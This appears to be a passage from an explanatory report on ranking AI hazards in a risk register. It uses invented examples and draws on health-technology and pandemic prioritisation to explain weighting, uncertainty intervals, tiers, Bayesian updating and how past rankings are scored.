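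*A model for priority setting of health technology assessment* (Mobinizadeh, Raeissi and colleagues, 2016) used pairwise comparisons to weight criteria for choosing which technologies Iran should assess. The World Health Organization also drew on multi-criteria methods for its list of priority diseases.

People often find it easier to compare two things than to divide 100 points among six. Comparing pairs also shows whether an expert's answers are consistent. An expert who says severity is three times as important as likelihood, and likelihood twice as important as difficulty of noticing, should also say severity is six times as important as difficulty of noticing. If they say "twice", the organiser can ask why. AHP can still calculate weights from contradictory answers, but the Government Analysis Function warns that this can have unpredictable consequences. It also says the standard method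 supports neither value curves nor swing weights. Asking whether severity is "more important" than likelihood has the same fault as asking a family about car safety.

The number of comparisons grows quickly. Six criteria need 15, but comparing 24 risks with each other would take 276 for every criterion.

AHP's best-known flaw is rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the options already on the list. It can happen when experts also compare the options in pairs, because the standard method converts their answers into shares that add up to 100% on each criterion. In the invented example below, cost and difficulty of noticing have equal weight. Experts judge that a typical voice-clone fraud costs three times as much as a typical case of wrong medical advice, but that the wrong advice is twice as hard to notice.

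| All figures invented | Loss per case | Difficulty of noticing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two hazards** | | | |
| Voice-clone fraud | 75% | 33% | 54% |
| Wrong medical advice | 25% | 67% | 46% |
| **After adding destroyed data** | | | |
| Voice-clone fraud | 43% | 30% | 36.4% |
| Wrong medical advice | 14% | 60% | 37.1% |
| Destroyed data | 43% | 10% | 26.4% |

Destroyed data costs as much per case as fraud but is only a third as hard to notice. Adding it to the ranking moves wrong medical advice above fraud, even though destroyed data comes last and the judgments about the other two haven't changed. This happens because destroyed data takes a large share of the first column, which cuts fraud's lead over medical advice there from 50 points to 29, while medical advice's lead in the second column hardly changes.

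Rank reversal would be a serious problem in a risk register, because new hazards keep arriving. A team could exploit it by proposing an entry that lowers its own product's rank. One fix is to score each hazard as a share of the highest score on the criterion instead of the total. Fraud would then stay ahead of medical advice, 75% to 67%, whether or not destroyed data was on the list. The order could still change if a new hazard set a new maximum. Direct rating has a similar weakness, since a new hazard can move the ends of the scale and make the old swing weights wrong. A scale with fixed ends, wide enough for hazards that nobody has listed yet, avoids the problem.

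### Testing the weights

Nobody can justify a weight to two decimal places, so an organisation needs to know how much each weight can change before the order does. In the first example, suppose difficulty of noticing keeps its weight of 0.2 and the remaining 0.8 is split between severity and likelihood. The biological weapon ranks last when severity's weight is below 0.36, second between 0.36 and 0.44, and first above 0.44. Managers who are unsure whether to give severity 0.35 or 0.45 therefore don't know whether the weapon should rank last or first.

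The analyst should first change one weight at a time to see which ones matter, then change several together, and do the same with the scores. In a worked example in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a modest change in the weights swaps the top two options, which then score 83 and 82.5. But the guide gives the new winner's score on one criterion as 40 in one table and 80 in the next, apparently by mistake. With a score of 40, the original leader would stay first under both sets of weights, so this discrepancy affects the ranking more than the change in weights does.

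If the hazards rank in the same order under every set of weights that someone would seriously defend, the organisation doesn't need to agree on the weights. Otherwise, people have to decide whose weights to use.

### Who should set the weights

Weights are value judgements, so expertise in the subject isn't enough to set them. A doctor may be best placed to estimate how many people a chatbot's mistakes will kill, but that doesn't tell us how much money should count as much as a death. The Government Analysis Function therefore has subject experts judge how each option performs and "decision stakeholders" supply the preferences. One person can hold both roles, but experts should keep their preferences out of the scores.

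Spain's network divides the work on new technologies in a similar way. Under the *Plan de Actuaciones en la Detección Temprana de Tecnologías Nuevas y Emergentes* (Baños Álvarez, Gutierrez Ibarluzea and colleagues, 2016), the assessment agencies search for technologies, filter them and provide supporting information. A department of the health ministry, which answers to an elected government, sets the priorities.

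The public can also help set the weights. *Design of a multiple criteria decision analysis framework* (Sánchez-Martínez, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, 2024) surveyed health professionals and the general public for a framework in the Spanish region of Murcia. The professionals answered more consistently, but the two groups' average weights were still given equal influence. This seems right, because consistent answers show that someone understood the questions, which is no reason to count their values for more.

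However, averaging weights can hide a disagreement. Suppose an AI company's managers choose the first example's weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and a public panel chooses 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With the average weights, the biological weapon scores 62.5 and wrong medical advice scores 61.5. The two look nearly tied, although the managers' weights put the weapon last and the public panel's put it first by 22 points. It would be more honest to publish both rankings and have a named person choose between them and explain the choice.

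A company also has a conflict of interest. Its managers tend to notice harms that lose the company money or customers, but much of the harm from AI falls on people who never used the product. The company can reasonably decide how to weigh its own financial losses, but a regulator or a panel that includes likely victims would have a stronger claim to decide how much a stranger's injury counts.

*Integrating MCDA and economic evaluation into a rule-based framework* describes a hospital method that takes its weights from a regional consultation and lets each institution adjust them to its own priorities. In an AI company, a product team with that freedom could adjust the weights until its own hazard ranked lower. This would be harder if the company fixed the weights before anyone saw the scores and recorded the reason for any later change.

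People affected by the ranking should also be able to challenge it. Oortwijn and colleagues argue that assessment agencies gain legitimacy by involving stakeholders in choosing and discussing criteria, publishing their reasons and hearing appeals. In their 2018 survey, 52% of agencies published their decisions and reasons, and another 40% did so to some extent. Only 24% had a public document explaining how to appeal.

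## Stating uncertainty and updating the ranking

A ranking might be wrong because its weights or scores are uncertain, or because the hazards keep changing. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies* found that about two thirds of the studies it reviewed dealt with uncertainty, mainly by testing whether the results held under different weights. An organisation should also vary its scores and report how much the ranking changes.

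### Rank intervals

A ranking can rest on strong evidence or on almost none. *Evaluating the Quality of Evidence from a Network Meta-Analysis* gives an invented example in which four medical treatments are ranked A, B, C, D although each has roughly a 25% chance of holding any of the four places. A rank interval, the range of positions a hazard could hold given the uncertainty in its scores, would reveal this problem. Hospital league tables often print intervals around the scores, but these provide little information about the ranks, according to *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data*, which says that rank intervals require a computer simulation.

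If a large panel has rated the hazards, the analyst can resample the experts. For a panel of 80, the computer draws 80 names at random, putting each name back after drawing it, so some experts appear more than once and others not at all. It averages their scores for each hazard and ranks the hazards. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of a hazard's ranks form its rank interval. Each expert's answers should stay together, because a pessimist tends to raise the scores of several hazards at once.

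With only a few experts, it is better to draw each hazard's harm from a distribution. Mengesha and colleagues use the log-normal distribution, which suits amounts that can't be negative and whose estimates could be wrong by a large factor. The analyst chooses a median and an uncertainty factor *u*, and the 95% range runs from the median divided by *u* to the median multiplied by *u*. The table below uses the central estimates from the first section, with a *u* of 1.6 for medical advice and fraud, 1.5 for destroyed data and 25 for the biological weapon.

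| Hazard (all figures invented, percentages rounded) | Median harm | 95% range | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 100 | 63 to 160 | 70% | 30% | 1% | 0% | 1 to 2 |
| Voice-clone fraud | 50 | 31 to 80 | 1% | 55% | 44% | 0% | 2 to 3 |
| Biological weapon | 40 | 1.6 to 1,000 | 29% | 16% | 22% | 34% | 1 to 4 |
| Destroyed data | 20 | 13 to 30 | 0% | 0% | 34% | 66% | 3 to 4 |

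The biological weapon ranks third by median, but it could hold any place. It is far more likely than fraud to come first, although its median is lower. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* warns against ranking treatments by their chance of being the best, because this can favour those with little evidence. *Exercise Interventions for PTSD* found such a case, in which resistance exercise had the highest chance of ranking first (47.9%) but yoga had the better average rank. For hazards, a high chance of ranking first and a wide interval are together a good reason to investigate, but they don't show that the hazard is large.

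An average rank can also mislead, because it hides how uncertain the rank is. Fraud averages 2.4 in this table and the weapon 2.6, but fraud is nearly always second or third, while the weapon could hold any rank. *Network meta-analysis explained* recommends reporting ranks with their 95% intervals rather than any single number.

These intervals are usually too narrow because resampling experts accounts only for chance differences in who joined the panel. If everyone on the panel shares a mistaken belief, the interval will be narrow and centered on the wrong value, and adding experts with the same belief will make it narrower.

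### Tiers instead of places

In *csranks*, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) calculated rank intervals for PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, using the 2018 mathematics scores of 37 countries. Their method compares each country with all the others and counts how many are clearly above it and how many clearly below. The United Kingdom ranked 13th. Six countries were clearly above it and 14 clearly below, so its true place could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have belonged in the top five. PISA tests a large sample of pupils in every country, whereas a ranking of AI hazards is usually based on a few dozen opinions.

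The same calculation can be done roughly for the five risks with the highest mean severity in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study. This version converts the published intervals for the chance of catastrophe into standard errors and treats the five estimates as independent. The largest gap, between dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and false information (12.8%), is 8.7 points with a standard error of about 3.4. That would look convincing if these were the only two risks, but it is the largest of ten gaps. After allowing for this, the calculation can't separate any pair at the 95% level, so each of the five could hold any place among them. The study's data are public, so anyone could improve on this by resampling the experts, many of whom rated several risks.

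These five risks belong in one tier. A workable rule is to put two hazards in the same tier unless one ranks above the other in at least 95% of the draws. Overlapping ranges alone don't put two hazards in the same tier. In the table above, the ranges for medical advice and fraud overlap, but medical advice is larger in 98% of draws, so they belong in different tiers.

Some hazards may still not fit clearly into one tier. Rising (2021), in *Uncertainty in Ranking*, describes uncertain rankings as partial orders, in which some pairs have a definite order and others don't. Hazard A may rank clearly above C while B can't be clearly separated from either, so B could go in A's tier or C's. The organisation has to judge which, and should mark B as borderline.

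Health agencies often publish tiers. *An Assessment of Antimicrobial Resistant Disease Threats in Canada* sorted 32 pathogens into four tiers, with four in the highest, and plotted each pathogen's score with a category for the quality of its data. That category would be useful in an AI risk register, where readers can't otherwise tell a measured score from a guess. In Germany, *Communicable Diseases Prioritized for Surveillance and Epidemiological Research* sorted 127 pathogens into four groups, with 26 in the highest. It formed the groups by dividing up a list of total scores, but a tier boundary that ignores uncertainty can separate two hazards whose scores are too uncertain to rank one above the other.

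### How far one incident should move an estimate

Suppose experts think that a new coding agent destroys data about 0.5 times per million uses, but they are far from sure. A gamma distribution, Gamma(*a*, *b*), can express both this estimate and its uncertainty. Its mean is *a*/*b*, and it carries about as much information as seeing *a* events in *b* million uses. Gamma(2, 4) has a mean of 0.5 and gives a 95% probability that the rate is between 0.06 and 1.4 per million.

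The update needs four more symbols:

- λ is the true harm rate per million uses, which nobody knows.
- *n* is the exposure, in millions of uses.
- *r* is the reporting probability.
- *k* is the number of reports that arrive.

If harms happen independently and at a steady rate, *k* follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Its mean is λ*rn*, which is the formula for expected reports from the section on incident records. The experts' starting belief, the prior, then changes into an updated belief, the posterior, by simple addition:

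**Gamma(*a*, *b*) becomes Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *rn*)**

One report now arrives from 10 million uses.

| All figures invented | 10% of harms reported | All harms reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the experts would have expected | 0.5 | 5 |
| Belief after one report | Gamma(3, 5), mean 0.6 | Gamma(3, 14), mean 0.21 |
| 95% range for the rate | 0.12 to 1.4 | 0.04 to 0.52 |
| Belief if no report had arrived | Gamma(2, 5), mean 0.4 | Gamma(2, 14), mean 0.14 |

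One report raises the estimate at 10% reporting, because it is slightly more than the experts expected, and lowers it at full reporting, because they expected five. The increase is small because, at 10% reporting, the 10 million uses provide only as much information as one million fully observed uses, while the prior counts for four million. A company that moved a hazard to the top of its list after one widely publicised incident would usually be overreacting.

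In practice, the reporting probability is uncertain. Suppose the company thinks 10% and 100% are equally likely. The chance of receiving exactly one report was 26% under the first assumption and 12% under the second, so the company should now give them weights of 69% and 31%. Its new estimate is 0.69 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.21, or about 0.48, almost the same as before the report.

Collecting more reports won't resolve this uncertainty. After 100 reports from a billion uses, the estimate would be 0.98 per million with 10% reporting and 0.10 with full reporting, and both assumptions would still be plausible. This is because the reports can only be used to estimate the product of λ and *r*. To separate them, the company has to measure reporting directly, for example by checking a random sample of sessions for destroyed data and finding out how many of the affected users had complained.

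The method also depends on counting events correctly. If one faulty update causes ten customers to lose data, there are ten harms but not ten independent pieces of evidence about the rate. A new version of the agent may also have a different rate. One simple remedy is to halve both parameters at each major release. Gamma(3, 5) would become Gamma(1.5, 2.5), which still has a mean of 0.6 but gives new data more weight.

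### Three orders from the same estimates

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, people could rank the hazards differently because they have different attitudes to risk.

| Hazard (all figures invented) | Possible losses in a year | Mean loss | Chance of losing $100 billion or more | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | $20 billion, every year | $20 billion | 0% | $20 billion |
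| Biological weapon | 0.05% chance of $10 trillion | $5 billion | 0.05% | $10 trillion |
| Destroyed data | 1% chance of $200 billion | $2 billion | 1% | $200 billion |

Wrong medical advice comes first by mean loss, destroyed data by the chance of catastrophe, and the biological weapon by the worst case.

Ranking by the mean is risk-neutral, because only the expected loss counts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the risk management standard ISO 31000 advises this approach. Ranking this way makes sense for an organisation that faces many separate risks and can survive any one of them.

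Someone who ranks hazards by the chance of catastrophe cares only whether losses stay below a threshold. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 billion might reason this way, since it can't lose more than everything it has. The approach suits a government less well, because it treats a loss of $10 trillion as no worse than one of $200 billion and ignores the $20 billion lost every year to medical advice.

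Ranking by the worst case is the most cautious approach, but it ignores probability. The biological attack would still rank first even if a safeguard made it a thousand times less likely. This approach can also move a hazard up the ranking just because someone has imagined a worse scenario, which almost anyone can do. An organisation that wants this much caution should at least set a minimum probability, as in the veto described in the previous section.

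For most organisations, ranking hazards by the mean is a sensible default, with the chance of catastrophe shown in the next column. If the two measures give different rankings, whoever chooses between them should explain the choice.

### When a test is worth more than a safeguard

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker has the information beforehand. It quantifies the first section's argument for investigating the biological weapon first.

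In that example, the company had to choose between a deletion safeguard that would prevent 16 units of harm and a measure that would prevent 20% of the weapon's harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the weapon's yearly harm is 10 units and a 10% chance that it is 310, for an average of 40. The measure against the weapon would prevent either 2 units or 62, for an average of 8, so a company with no further information should buy the deletion safeguard.

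A perfect test would show which figure was right. There is a 90% chance that the company would still buy the deletion safeguard, preventing 16 units of harm, and a 10% chance that it would switch safeguards and prevent 62. With the test, the company would therefore prevent an average of 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 62 = 20.6 units, which is 4.6 more than without it.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the company tests whether its model can guide novices through difficult laboratory steps, and the test raises an alarm in 80% of cases when the harm is large and 10% when it is small. An alarm would then occur 17% of the time and raise the chance of large harm from 10% to 47%. After an alarm, the measure against the weapon would prevent about 30 units on average, so the company should switch to it. Averaged over alarms and non-alarms, the company would prevent 18.4 units, 2.4 more than without the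 test. If the test costs less than preventing 2.4 units in some other way, the company should run it before buying either measure.

A less accurate test could be worth nothing. If half of the cases with small harm also set off the alarm, the measure against the weapon would prevent only about 11 units of harm on average after an alarm. The company would then keep the deletion safeguard whatever the result, so it should not pay for the test.

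### When to leave a hazard unranked

An organisation needs a rule for when to admit that it doesn't know where a hazard belongs. It could mark an entry "cannot be ranked yet" if any of these is true:

- The experts' plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, the limit at which Mengesha and colleagues abstain.
- The rank interval covers more than half of the list.
- The hazard changes tier when the analyst varies the reporting probability between two values that someone would seriously defend.

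The biological weapon meets the first two conditions in the table of rank intervals because its range spans a factor of 625. The software that Mengesha and colleagues use to search incident databases applies a separate rule to trends, reporting none if either period has fewer than three matching incidents.

Sometimes the whole list is too uncertain to rank. Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009), in *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, measure this with "rankability", the share of the variation between scores that comes from true differences and not from chance:

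**rankability = τ² / (τ² + s²)**

Here τ² is the variance of the true differences and *s*² is the typical variance of the error in one score. For the pregnancy rates of 13 Dutch fertility clinics, these were 0.08 and 0.008, which gives a rankability of about 0.9. Lingsma and colleagues suggest that a rankability above 0.7 is reasonable, but acknowledge that this is a value judgement. Ten stroke centres had a rankability of only 0.55 because they had treated few patients. The rough method used earlier gives a rankability of about 0.45 for the chances of catastrophe from the Delphi study's top five risks. All 24 risks together would probably have a higher rankability because their chances of catastrophe differ more.

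A hazard marked "cannot be ranked yet" must not be treated as if it were at the bottom of the list. Each of these entries should have an owner, a description of the evidence that would settle its place, and a deadline for collecting that evidence. Until then, the company could treat the hazard as belonging to the highest tier that its interval reaches. *Prioritizing Emerging Zoonoses in The Netherlands*, which ranked diseases that spread from animals to people, handled uncertainty earlier, when scoring each pathogen. If its experts were unsure how a pathogen scored on a criterion, they assigned it to more than one level.

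### Review dates and early reviews

Every entry needs a review date, which should depend on how quickly its evidence becomes outdated. A company might review its top tier every three months and the others every six, but bring the date forward for any product whose use will double before then. Data on the most recent incidents will always be incomplete, so Mengesha and colleagues' software leaves out the three months before each search.

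A new capability should trigger an immediate review, because the old estimate was based on a system without it. Examples include a model passing a biology test that its predecessor failed and a coding agent gaining permission to change live databases.

A jump in exposure is another trigger for updating the ranking. If the harm rate stays the same, harm grows in proportion to use, so the company can work out in advance how much growth would change the order. In the table of rank intervals, medical advice causes twice as much harm as fraud. If use of the voice tool doubled while use of the chatbot stayed level, the two harms would be equal. The company could therefore set the trigger below that point, at 50% growth.

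The third is a cluster of near misses, with a threshold high enough that chance alone rarely triggers a review. Suppose a company tracks 20 hazards, each with an average of two near misses a month (invented figures). If six near misses in a month triggered a review, chance alone would cause about four reviews a year across all 20 hazards. A threshold of seven would reduce that to about one. The company should also check whether the count rose only because staff got better at reporting near misses.

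An early review needs to cover only the hazard concerned and those ranked next to it. The company should date and keep every earlier version of the ranking, including the probabilities behind it, so that it can later compare its forecasts with what happened.

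## What rankings of health and biological threats foresaw and missed

Few organisations have checked their old rankings against what happened, but health agencies, ecologists and a British public inquiry have looked back at several past lists of drugs, diseases and invasive species. Their findings are the nearest thing to a track record for the methods in the previous sections.

### How to score an old ranking

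A hit is a listed hazard that caused harm within the period the list covered. A false alarm is a listed hazard that didn't, and a miss is an unlisted hazard that did. Suppose a company considered 100 hazards and put ten on its priority list for the year.

| All figures invented | Caused serious harm | Caused none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 4 hits | 6 false alarms | 10 |
| Not on the list | 4 misses | 86 | 90 |

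Four of the ten warnings came true (40%), and the list included four of the eight harmful hazards (50%). The company needs both figures, because it could have caught all eight by listing everything. The share of correct calls is much less useful, because the company was right about 90 of the 100 hazards but would have been right about 92 with an empty list.

The company's list scored four hits, while ten hazards picked at random would have scored 0.8 on average. A fairer comparison is with a naive list, such as the ten hazards with the most reported incidents in the previous year. If that list had scored three hits, the company's panels and scoring would have added only one.

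A correct forecast is also useless if it comes too late to act on. If a deletion safeguard takes four months to build, a warning two months before a coding agent destroys a database leaves too little time to build it.

Counting hits and misses is a poor way to test lists of rare catastrophes. If an AI-assisted biological attack has a 0.05% chance of happening each year, listing it will look like a false alarm in 1,999 years out of 2,000, even if the estimate is right. When a list gives probabilities, a better test is calibration across many hazards, such as whether about one in ten of those rated at 10% occurred.

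Warnings can also change the outcome. If a company ranks data destruction as its top hazard, adds a safeguard and then loses no data, the ranking looks wrong because it led the company to prevent the loss. The company can partly correct for this by recording how it responded to each warning, counting the deletions the safeguard blocked, and comparing itself with companies that did nothing. Publicity can instead make a ranking look more accurate than it is. People who have read a warning about chatbots are more likely to notice and report bad advice, so a larger share of incidents may be reported for listed hazards than for unlisted ones.

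Entries in a ranking need to be specific enough to check. *Trouble on the horizon* (Hulme, 2024), a review of ways to anticipate biological invasions, discusses prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A market needs a question as exact as whether foot and mouth disease will establish itself in New Zealand's livestock by a given date. An entry such as "wrong medical advice" has no date or threshold, so nobody could settle a bet on it.

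### New health technologies

Spain's network of assessment agencies has checked its own horizon scanning. Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues counted 338 technologies that the network identified between 2016 and 2023, about half of them treatments and a quarter diagnostic tools. The main sources were the biomedical press, the research database PubMed and industry, which together supplied roughly two thirds of the technologies. Of the technologies from those sources, 31% later had a full assessment report, and the scanners had identified every one of them three years before its report.

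Three years is a useful lead time, but counting how many listed technologies later received a full assessment isn't a fair test of foresight. The same network scans for technologies and assesses them, so listing a technology may itself lead to an assessment, and even random picks would score well if the agencies assessed them all. An assessment also doesn't show that a technology mattered, since it may conclude that hospitals should ignore it.

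The remaining 69% aren't all false alarms, because a technology that the scanners found in 2023 had little time to reach a full assessment before the study ended. The published results also leave out any misses, meaning technologies that the agencies assessed without having spotted them first.

*Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) followed 693 topics that the NIHR Innovation Observatory in England sent to NICE between April 2017 and October 2021. Each topic was a medicine for a particular use. NICE prioritised 94% of them, but the observatory chooses topics to fit NICE's remit, so the figure mainly shows that the two organisations agree on which topics NICE should consider.

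By November 2021, NICE had published guidance on only 70 of the topics (10%). Work on another 137 (20%) had stopped, most often because the company had withdrawn its licence application or decided not to send NICE any evidence. NICE had returned 27 to the observatory, usually because they had arrived too early, and most of the rest were still in progress. Khan and colleagues call the companies' decisions "wild cards", because companies made them after the observatory had sent NICE the topic, and the observatory's scanners had no routine way to detect them. A ranking of AI hazards would have the same problem if a developer cancelled a product or released one early.

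About 85% of the topics with published guidance concerned medicines already licensed for another use. New uses of existing medicines are easier to foresee than new drugs. A simple list of existing medicines in trials for new uses might have included many of these topics, and comparing that list with the scan's results would show how much the scanning added.

Researchers have checked longer-range forecasts even less. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) found 15 studies that predicted health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead. Thirteen consulted experts, and five used Delphi surveys. A second review, *Past speculations of future health technologies* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2017), collected the 685 technologies these studies had predicted, from electronic prescriptions to artificial brain cells. The forecasts looked 11.6 years ahead on average, and the studies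 dated from 1986 to 2010, so many of the deadlines had passed. Neither review tested whether the predictions had come true. Some would be hard to test, because 78 had no usable date and about half didn't fit a single area of disease.

The 2016 review found only two earlier studies of accuracy. In the first, Douw and Vondeling tested oncologists' predictions about the impact of new cancer drugs over five years. The oncologists were good at recognising drugs that would have little impact but missed 37% of the drugs that needed guidance. In the second, Lerner and colleagues checked 20 predictions about four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery, and found that five were wrong. The researchers attributed the errors to a lack of information about when the technologies would be available, unusual licensing decisions, and the difficulty of predicting what insurers would pay.

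The oncologists' errors would be more serious in a ranking of hazards, because missing a drug delays guidance, while missing a hazard may leave people with no protection. An AI company that expected its experts to miss a third of the important hazards should regularly recheck some of those it ranked lowest.

### ECRI's past lists

ECRI's list of health technology hazards dates from 2008, according to its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2024 Executive Brief*. *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards* (2024) describes the entries as priorities for the coming year. They are not forecasts, and many come from incidents that have already hurt someone. This weakens the list as a test of foresight, though it should otherwise be a closer test because it ranks hazards instead of technologies.

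Two of ECRI's entries on cyberattacks followed famous cases. Ransomware topped the list for 2018, which ECRI published six months after the WannaCry attack had disrupted hospitals across England. Vulnerable technology vendors ranked third for 2025, after a ransomware attack in February 2024 had shut down Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for much of American healthcare. Both entries could still have helped hospitals prepare for the next attack. The deaths from misconnected tubing also came before the 2026 list.

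On ECRI's annual list of health technology hazards, AI rose from fifth for 2024 (as poor governance of AI in medical technology) to first for 2025 and 2026, although the entries differed in scope. Miliard's *A new risk atop ECRI's annual health tech hazards list* reported ECRI's warning that AI could put patients at significant risk if hospitals did not assess and manage it properly.

The chatbot entry for 2026 is the closest of these to a forecast, because ECRI listed it before anyone had counted the injuries. Nobody can score it yet, because there is no central count of those injuries.

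It is unclear whether anyone has systematically checked ECRI's lists against later harm. An analyst could count the serious injuries from each year's ten hazards over the following year, then do the same for a naive list of the previous year's most reported problems. ECRI's long run of lists and the millions of safety reports its affiliate holds would help. The analyst would have to allow for hospitals fixing a problem, or staff reporting it more often, because they had read about it.

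### The WHO's list and "Disease X"

The World Health Organization's R&D Blueprint is a plan to speed up work on vaccines, treatments and tests for diseases that could cause an international emergency and have few or no such tools. *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how 24 experts revised the plan's list of priority diseases in January 2017.

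The experts started with 18 diseases, eight from the 2015 list and ten new candidates. They kept all eight for scoring and used a two-step Delphi to narrow down the new candidates. Each expert rated every new candidate from 0 to 1,000, where 1,000 meant a perfect fit with the Blueprint's purpose. They selected five, which made a shortlist of 13.

In the multi-criteria analysis that followed, the experts scored each of the 13 diseases from 0 to 10 on every criterion, such as how easily the disease spreads between people. WHO staff then calculated total scores with a version of the analytic hierarchy process, using weights that a different group of experts had already set.

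The totals formed three tiers. The top tier contained Ebola, Marburg, Zika, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. The experts disagreed too much for the scores to separate the diseases in the lower tiers, so they settled the rest of the list in another Delphi round.

The tiers stayed the same when the team changed the weights and when it reran the data in a different program. One heavily weighted criterion, the lack of countermeasures, had almost no effect because every disease on the shortlist lacked them. Swing weights would have revealed this in advance. These checks showed that the ranking was stable, but not whether it included the next pandemic. Si Mehand and colleagues were also concerned about recall bias, because the diseases with the most support had all caused recent major outbreaks.

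The 2018 list kept both coronaviruses and added "Disease X", a placeholder for a serious epidemic from a pathogen not yet known to infect people. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* reports that six of the ten listed pathogens caused outbreaks that same year. This is weak evidence of foresight, because some of them, such as Lassa virus, cause outbreaks almost every year. A list of the previous year's outbreaks might have done as well.

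COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019. Whether the WHO's list predicted it depends on what counts as a hit. The disease itself couldn't have been on the list, because nobody had found the virus yet. The list did include SARS, a close relative, though, so the WHO had identified the right family of viruses years ahead. Disease X also fits, but it deserves no credit as a prediction because it would have fitted any new pathogen.

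It was useful as a reason to prepare without knowing the pathogen. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, invested in vaccines for listed diseases such as MERS and in platforms, which are vaccine-making methods that developers can quickly adapt to a new pathogen. An AI company could similarly set aside money for unlisted hazards and spend it on measures that would help with many of them, such as a fast way to withdraw a model.

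The list achieved less in other respects. When COVID-19 arrived, there was still no licensed vaccine for SARS or MERS. As a list of research priorities, it also couldn't increase hospitals' supply of masks or governments' capacity to test people.

The new virus was also hard to detect early. PREDICT, an American government programme, scanned internet reports and sampled wildlife to find dangerous animal viruses. Hulme notes that it failed to give early warning of them, and that the government closed it after a decade, a few months before the pandemic. Automated scans tend to collect so much irrelevant material that a weak signal is easy to miss.

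### Britain's pandemic planning

While the WHO placed coronaviruses in its top tier, the British government prepared mainly for influenza. In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* concluded that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and that leaving this scenario out of the national risk assessment was a fundamental error.

In its public risk register for 2017, the British government included new infectious diseases but expected an outbreak to kill up to 100 people. COVID-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. A hazard can therefore count as foreseen because it was on the list, even if its severity was rated so low that nobody prepared properly for it.

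NHS Providers (2024), which represents English hospital trusts and other health services, summarises five flaws that the Inquiry found in the government's approach to risk:

- It relied too much on one scenario, an influenza pandemic.
- It planned to cope with the disease's effects, not to stop it spreading.
- It gave too little thought to how one risk can set off others.
- It overlooked long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people.
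- It didn't connect the risk assessment closely enough to the plan for dealing with it.

The second and fifth flaws concern what the government did with its ranking. One group of officials worked on pandemic influenza and another on rarer, more dangerous infections. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody had properly considered whether the second group's work could help contain a pandemic. An official whose job included pandemic preparedness told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

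Hindsight makes threats look easier to rank than they were. Influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so ranking it first was reasonable. Inquiries also examine only the disasters that happened, which leaves out others that were equally plausible. The stronger criticism is that officials prepared for one disease when some measures, such as contact tracing, would have worked against several.

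The Inquiry recommended replacing the single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk with a wider range of scenarios. The same advice applies to an AI risk register. If a company's only scenario for biological weapons were a novice who asked a chatbot for instructions, its safeguards might not stop an expert who used the chatbot to save time.

### Britain's ranking of invasive species

Ecologists have made the most thorough check of an old ranking. In 2013, 28 experts ranked the non-native plants and animals most likely to arrive in Great Britain within ten years, establish themselves and damage native wildlife. Five groups of experts considered 591 species and scored each from 1 to 5 for its likelihood of arriving, of establishing itself and of affecting wildlife. They then multiplied the three scores, for a maximum of 125 (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014, *Horizon scanning for invasive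 alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*).

The scores were a starting point for a two-day workshop, where the experts could overrule them. The experts had planned to rank every species individually but soon agreed that this was unachievable and not necessarily desirable. Instead, they put the quagga mussel, which had scored 125, in first place and sorted the next 29 species into groups. They classed the rest of the shortlist as medium risk, unranked.

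Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, checked which of the 92 shortlisted species had arrived by the end of 2022. Arrival meant that the species had entered the wild, and establishment meant that it had a self-sustaining population there. Their records give these totals:

| Place on the 2013 list | Species | Arrived | Established |
|---|---|---|---|
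| 1 to 10 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 2 |
| 11 to 20 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 1 |
| 21 to 30 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2 |
| 31 to 92 | 62 | 15 (24%) | 4 |
| All | 92 | 31 (34%) | 9 |

Nine of the top ten species arrived, including the raccoon, the American lobster and the yellow-legged hornet. Only the round goby, a fish, did not. Below the top ten, the order was much less informative, and the third group had one more arrival than the second.

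Another 112 non-native species arrived that were not on the list, so it included 31 of 143 arrivals, or 22%. That percentage is a harsh measure because the experts wanted to list only harmful species. A quick review of the 112 found 24 that may be harmful and 22 whose effects are uncertain. If only the 24 are harmful, the list included 56% of the harmful arrivals (31 of 55). If the 22 uncertain species are harmful too, it included 40% (31 of 77). Both percentages would be lower if any of the 31 listed arrivals were harmless.

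The experts' scores for arrival predicted arrivals only about as well as a simple rule based on whether a species had reached Britain before 2013. In a statistical model, a shortlisted species had a 52% chance of arriving if it had reached Britain before then and a 23% chance if it hadn't. Of the 46 species that the experts gave the top score, 22 arrived (48%), compared with nine of the other 46 (20%).

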